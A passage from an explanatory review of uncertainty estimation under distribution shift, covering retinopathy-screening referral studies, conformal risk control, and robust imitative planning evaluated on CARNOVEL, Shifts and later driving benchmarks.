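Large pretrained networks have not solved the problem. *Plex* (2022), a Google study by Tran, Liu and colleagues, used RETINA to test vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, that had been pretrained on very large image collections. Pretraining alone did not help with retinopathy diagnosis, but extensions designed to improve reliability did. Even the extended models did worse than the best earlier ensemble on nearly every measure in one comparison, though they did better on every measure in another.

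A small study from July, *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026), shows a more complete breakdown. Mardhani took RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, and trained only new final layers on APTOS. One of these was a version of SNGP, a method meant to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. On 366 APTOS photographs, the SNGP model missed 3 diseased cases, and referring 20% of the photographs caught all three.

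The same model then missed 616 of 844 diseased cases in DDR, another public collection. Referring the 20% of cases with the highest entropy removed only 97 of those misses, while random referral would have removed about 123. Unlike in RETINA, diagnostic performance also collapsed, with an AUC of 58%. Final layers trained on DDR did better. With one of them, referring 20% of cases cut the misses from 129 to 72. The study covers one model and one transfer between two datasets, so it illustrates the risk of testing a system only on data from its original source but is weak evidence about SNGP in general.

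In November 2026, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, with 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. They tested three model configurations each for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. They judged referral mainly by the error rate on cases not referred, averaged over referral rates. In all nine combinations of disease and configuration, ranking cases by the spread of an ensemble's predictions gave more errors than ranking them by the plain confidence of one network.

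The ensemble's total predictive entropy still roughly tied with plain confidence in most of the nine settings. Spread and mutual information, which measure only disagreement, did worse. The result supports RETINA's choice of total uncertainty. It is less informative about full deep ensembles, because Jebeli and colleagues trained five final layers on top of one frozen network, so the members shared nearly all their weights and had little room to disagree.

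In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a fully fine-tuned network. They tried to predict which automatic decisions would be unsafe in a test covering many eye diseases. Predictive entropy separated unsafe decisions from safe ones with an AUC of 70.4%, compared with 63.3% for mutual information from MC dropout.

Jebeli and colleagues took their test photographs from datasets that also supplied training data, so their comparison does not test performance on unfamiliar hospitals. Even so, no method could handle more than 6% of retinopathy cases automatically while keeping the error rate on those cases at 5%. Averaging predictions over randomly altered copies of each photograph greatly improved referral for macular degeneration in two of the three configurations, but worsened it for retinopathy in all three.

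Jebeli and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues (2026) on aspects of retinopathy screening that RETINA leaves out. These include whether a model is uncertain about the same cases as clinicians and whether its behaviour stays consistent after an update.

Another approach is to give more weight to doubt about dangerous grades. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into one contribution for each grade $k$:

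$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of that grade in one pass and $\bar p_k$ is its average over passes. Suppose the variance is 0.004. A severe grade with an average probability of 0.05 then contributes 0.04, but one with an average of 0.5 contributes only 0.004. The score therefore picks out scans that look mostly healthy but on which some passes suggest serious disease.

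On pooled EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2 photographs, this score reduced the rate of missed serious cases, averaged over referral rates, by 34.7% compared with mutual information. Mutual information is a weak baseline, given its results against plain confidence in the study by Jebeli and colleagues. Because the datasets were pooled, the test included no new source of data. The score also cannot flag a missed case when every pass agrees.

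### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from observed errors instead of trusting a network's uncertainty to have the right scale. It uses a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set level. Sulman and colleagues apply a version called conformal risk control. They count a decision as unsafe if the overall verdict of normal or abnormal is wrong, or if the system misses a disease that is present. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ calibration photographs that are unsafe and that the system would still accept at threshold $\lambda$. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

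$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for an error on the next photograph. With 384 calibration photographs and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the system may accept at most 18 unsafe decisions, or 4.7% of the set. On average, the system will then accept unsafe decisions on no more than 5% of new photographs. This holds even if the network is bad, because a bad network has to refer more cases. On test photographs from the same collection, the system accepted about 37% of cases.

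The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning roughly that the calibration photographs and the new ones come from the same source. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Sulman and colleagues cite earlier work in medical imaging in which conformal predictors were unreliable when the images or the mix of labels changed.

Jebeli and colleagues tested a method that outputs a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included the right answer for 86% to 95% of photographs, depending on the disease and model. The calibration and test photographs came from the same pool, as the guarantee requires. They did not study how large the sets were, which matters a great deal in a two-class task because a set containing both "healthy" and "diseased" is always right, but in practice the patient is then sent to a doctor. A new clinic could restore the guarantee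 by calibrating on its own patients, but specialists would first have to grade a few hundred photographs there.

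## The 2020 study of driving in unfamiliar scenes

A moving car needs a plan even when its planner is uncertain, whereas a retina scan can wait for a doctor. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) therefore studied whether a car can recognize an unfamiliar scene, drive through it safely, and learn from an expert when it can't. They built a planner called robust imitative planning (RIP) and a benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes called CARNOVEL.

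### How robust imitative planning works

RIP is a form of imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy recorded expert behaviour. It extends the deep imitative model (DIM), a planner by Nicholas Rhinehart, Rowan McAllister and Sergey Levine, who also worked on RIP. They introduced DIM in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) and trained it on 25 hours of simulated driving. The model takes an observation $x$ of the scene and a candidate path $y$, a sequence of future positions $s_1, \dots, s_T$. It scores how likely an expert would be to drive that path:

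$$q(y\mid x;\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(s_t;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t).$$

The mean $\mu_t$ and spread $\Sigma_t$ of each position depend on the scene and on the earlier positions in the path. This lets the model represent a fork in the road, because a first step to the left moves all the later means to the left.

DIM uses one such model. RIP trains an ensemble of $K$ models, each on its own random resample of the demonstrations, and uses their scores in two ways. To detect novelty, it computes the variance of the log-scores for a path:

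$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k[\log q(y\mid x;\theta_k)].$$

A high variance marks the scene as unfamiliar. To choose a path, RIP combines the log-scores into one number, adds a term that rewards ending near the goal, and searches for the path with the highest total. A conventional controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Filos and colleagues assume that the car knows its position accurately and that a navigation system supplies the goals.

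The important choice is how to combine the log-scores. In this invented example, three models score three paths:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best | Worst | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | −1 | −8 | −9 | −1 | −9 | −6.0 | 12.7 |
| Path 2 | −9 | −2 | −8 | −2 | −9 | −6.3 | 9.6 |
| Path 3 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | 0.2 |

The best-case version, RIP-BCM, ranks paths by their highest score from any model and selects path 1, which is very unlikely under two of the three models. The worst-case version, RIP-WCM, uses the lowest score instead and selects path 3, whose scores are neither high nor very low under any model. The model-averaging version, RIP-MA, also selects path 3.

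Filos and colleagues derive RIP-MA from Bayesian decision theory, but it is more cautious than ordinary Bayesian averaging, which averages the probabilities themselves and not their logarithms. In the example, the average probabilities are about 0.123, 0.045 and 0.014, so ordinary averaging would take path 1. When the disagreement is small, the two are related by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k \;\approx\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(y).$$

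RIP-MA is therefore roughly ordinary averaging with a penalty for disagreement. Ordinary averaging is closer to the best-case version, RIP-BCM. The average of $K$ probabilities is at least the largest one divided by $K$, so its logarithm is at most $\log K$ below the best score, or 1.1 for three models. RIP-BCM is thus a useful comparison for showing roughly what an ensemble would do without the added caution.

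Like mutual information, the variance is zero when all the models agree, so it can miss a bad path that they all reject equally.

### CARNOVEL

CARNOVEL runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Agents learn only from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, Town01. Earlier planners had succeeded almost every time when trained in Town01 and tested in Town02, but those tests varied the weather and traffic more than the shape of the roads. CARNOVEL has 27 tasks: 7 turns at unusual angles, 11 routes through a busy town, 4 hills and 5 roundabouts. Each planner attempts every task ten times from randomised starting conditions, and an attempt succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an infraction.

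Filos and colleagues also defined three scores for behaviour under distribution shift. The detection score is the correlation between uncertainty and infractions. The recovery score is the share of manoeuvres that a planner completes in scenes where planners that ignore uncertainty fail. The adaptation score is the improvement in success rate as an expert supplies more demonstrations.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last row gives results for a planner that reads the simulation's exact state, including the positions of other vehicles, instead of using sensors.

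| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (one model) | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| RIP-BCM (best case) | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP-MA (average) | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP-WCM (worst case) | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |
| Privileged planner | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

RIP-BCM did slightly better than DIM on two kinds of task and worse on the other two, so having several models was not enough. The two cautious versions beat both methods on all four kinds of task. The gain therefore seems to come from avoiding paths that the models disagree about. This is the clearest evidence in the study that epistemic uncertainty can improve decisions, though even the cautious versions failed at most roundabouts.

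The privileged planner matched RIP in the busy town but failed almost everywhere else. The busy town's main difficulty may be other traffic, where better information about nearby vehicles helps. The other three categories test unfamiliar road shapes. RIP's advantage is less consistent on infractions per kilometre. In abnormal turns, RIP-MA had a higher infraction rate than DIM (7.9 against 5.6 in the paper's units), even though it succeeded more often.

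### How much do 27 tasks show?

RIP-WCM's success rate in abnormal turns is 87.1 ± 14.2, and DIM's is 74.3 ± 11.3. The paper labels these error bars as standard errors. If that label is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The error bars seem to be standard deviations across the ten rounds of attempts. For example, RIP-WCM's score on roundabouts is 42.0 ± 6.3. If it completed two of the five roundabouts in each of nine rounds and three in the tenth, the mean would be 42% and the standard deviation 6.3 points. Similar calculations reproduce all eight error bars for DIM and the three RIP versions on hills and roundabouts. The standard error of a ten-round average would be about a third as large, so random starting conditions probably don't explain the main differences.

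The small number of scenes is a more serious problem. If every roundabout attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, the results would vary by about 22 percentage points from round to round. They varied by only 6, presumably because RIP-WCM completed the same two roundabouts nearly every time. Ten attempts at a roundabout therefore give little more information than one. In effect, RIP-WCM could handle about two of the five roundabouts and DIM about one. This is weak evidence about roundabouts in general, and repeating the attempts does not measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

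RIP also did better than DIM on real recordings. The planners predicted the human driver's path in nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. RIP-WCM's average error was 3.29 metres in Boston and 3.43 in Singapore, about 10% below DIM's 3.64 and 3.82. RIP-BCM's error was between the two in both cities, so the ensemble helped here even when planning was not cautious. But Filos and colleagues could not control how the dataset was split and do not present this as a test under distribution shift.

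The nuScenes test also compares predictions with a recording. A planner with a small error on a recording may still crash when its own actions determine what happens next. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that errors weighted by model uncertainty can be used to estimate collisions and traffic infractions in actual driving.

### Can the uncertainty predict a crash?

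The evidence for detection is weaker than for recovery. Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes in which each planner crashed and recorded its uncertainty four seconds before the accident. They chose four seconds based on research into drivers' reaction times. They report that RIP's variance was a useful warning, but DIM's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns its own path a low probability, was not.

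They plot the accuracy of these warnings against the uncertainty threshold but give no false alarm rate. The test as they describe it contains only crashes, so an alarm that was always on would have caught all 50. A useful alarm must also stay off during safe driving, especially if it hands control to a passenger. The plot does not show the correlation that defines the detection score.

The test also can't show which part of RIP was responsible for the difference, because each planner was evaluated on its own crashes and the two uncertainty measures are different quantities. Testing the ensemble's average negative log-likelihood on the same scenes would have helped separate the value of disagreement from the value of having several models.

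The recovery score counts only scenes where planners that ignore uncertainty fail, so those planners score zero more or less by definition. Filos and colleagues say that RIP scores higher than the baselines but give no separate figure, and the success rates are more informative.

*CATPlan* (2025) uses a better measure of detection, average precision, which falls when many alarms are false. It trains a model to estimate collision risk from a driving network's internal representations. On NeuroNCAP, a simulated test of dangerous situations, the model's average precision was 54.8% higher in relative terms than that of a baseline that compares the car's planned path with the forecast paths of other road users. This is good evidence that planners contain usable information about coming crashes, but because the result comes from a model trained to predict collisions, it does not show that RIP's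 variance is a reliable warning.

### Asking an expert

RIP still failed in many scenes, so Filos and colleagues added a version called AdaRIP that can ask for help, the driving counterpart of referring a scan to a doctor. It works in a loop:

1. AdaRIP chooses a path in the usual way and computes the variance of its log-scores.
2. If the variance is below a threshold, the car follows the path.
3. If the variance is above the threshold, an expert supplies a path and the car follows that instead.
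4. AdaRIP stores the expert's path with the observation and updates its models on the stored examples.

The researchers propose setting the threshold on validation data to reach a chosen rate of missed warnings. This does not limit how often the system requests help.

Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on four of the tasks that RIP found hardest, one from each category, with the CARLA autopilot as the expert. Success rates rose as the number of demonstrations went from zero to three. But the plots cover learning on individual tasks, and the paper does not show whether a demonstration at one roundabout helps at another. They acknowledge that AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, and that it uses demonstrations inefficiently. They leave both problems to future work.

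The simulated expert, an autopilot, can supply a path at once, whereas a passenger has to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take the wheel. AdaRIP's results support learning from corrections, but they do not show that a handover to a human would be safe.

*Centaur* (2025) updates a planner during driving without an expert. It takes data from the preceding moments and adjusts the planner's weights in one step to reduce cluster entropy, a measure of the planner's uncertainty. It ranked first on navtest, a public planning benchmark, with notable gains in time to collision. Without an expert to supply new information, the planner can become more certain of a wrong path, so lower uncertainty after an update is not itself a sign of safety.

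### RIP on real distribution shifts

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) used RIP as the baseline for a much larger test. The driving part of its public dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five, so the task is forecasting rather than planning. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and include rain and snow.

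The researchers used the averaging version of RIP with two kinds of underlying model, DIM and a simpler behavioural cloning network (BC). For an ensemble of five DIM models, the average error of the best predicted path rose from 0.73 metres on familiar scenes to 0.92 on shifted ones. The uncertainty estimates were practically no better than chance at telling shifted scenes from familiar ones, with an AUC between 49% and 53% for every model reported. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how traffic will move is so high everywhere that it hides any effect of location.

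The same uncertainty was still useful for finding bad predictions, so an uncertainty estimate can rank errors well even if it cannot distinguish one city from another. Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions with the correct answers a few at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over all replacement rates. If the uncertainty were random, this average would be half the original error, or about 32.6 for the BC ensemble and 28.4 for the DIM ensemble on their main error measure. The actual averages were 10.6 and 15.2, respectively.

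Disagreement between models added little to the ranking of predictions in Shifts. A single DIM model, which has no other model to disagree with, scored 14.3, slightly better than the ensemble of five. A single BC model scored 12.9, somewhat worse than its ensemble. In CARNOVEL, by contrast, disagreement was valuable for choosing a path.

### Better driving without an ensemble

Other researchers later improved on RIP's CARNOVEL results. In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) use separate modules to identify obstacles, propose several goals the car might aim for, and plan a path it can physically follow. They express the goals relative to the road's centreline, so the model represents a bend or a roundabout more like a straight road.

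The planner built by Francis and colleagues completed 80% of roundabout attempts, about twice RIP-WCM's rate. It also did better in the busy town (76%) and on hills (100%), but slightly worse in abnormal turns (83%). It does not use disagreement within an ensemble, which suggests that building in knowledge of roads and vehicles can matter more than caution about what a network has failed to learn. The comparison is imperfect because Francis and colleagues list RIP's published numbers alongside their own from CARLA 0.9.6, and they warn that changes in this version mean its results cannot be compared with those from earlier ones. In the busy town, their planner also committed 5.5 infractions per kilometre, against 3.2 for RIP-WCM.

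The test with the widest range of new streets is in *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026). It took planners trained on nuPlan, a dataset of driving in the United States and Singapore, and tested them without retraining in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. The scenes come from drone recordings and have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan. The overall score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, rule-following and comfort. In this table, other road users replay their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

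| Planner | Type | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | Progress along route | Scenes without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 89% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 79% |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 89% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 86% |

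Scores on familiar data barely predicted this. CaRL and PLUTO were one point apart on nuPlan and 36 points apart in the new cities. The two had nearly the same collision rate, but PLUTO covered less than half as much of its route, which explains much of the difference. When the simulated traffic could react to the car, PLUTO's score rose to 63.0, against 70.3 for CaRL, so part of the gap depends on how the simulator treats other road users. CaRL also had an advantage because its training reward was closely aligned with the benchmark's score. It was the only reinforcement learning planner tested, so the study is weak evidence for reinforcement learning in general.

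Canevaro and colleagues also disturbed the steering and acceleration on familiar nuPlan scenes. Under the strongest sustained disturbance, CaRL's score fell from 93.9 to 87.1 and PlanTF's from 84.3 to 42.7. An imitation planner sees mostly good driving in training, so it gets little practice at correcting its own errors, and a series of small mistakes can take it outside its training distribution even on a familiar street. CARNOVEL's demonstrations also contain few such corrections, because its autopilot drove without these disturbances.

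Tests without retraining are becoming more common. *G2DP* (2026), for instance, evaluates another nuPlan-trained planner on 411 scenes from the same drone recordings. But *Shift & Drift* measures only how well the car drives and gives no credit for a correct warning. A planner that recognised an unfamiliar street and stopped to ask for help would lose points for lack of progress.
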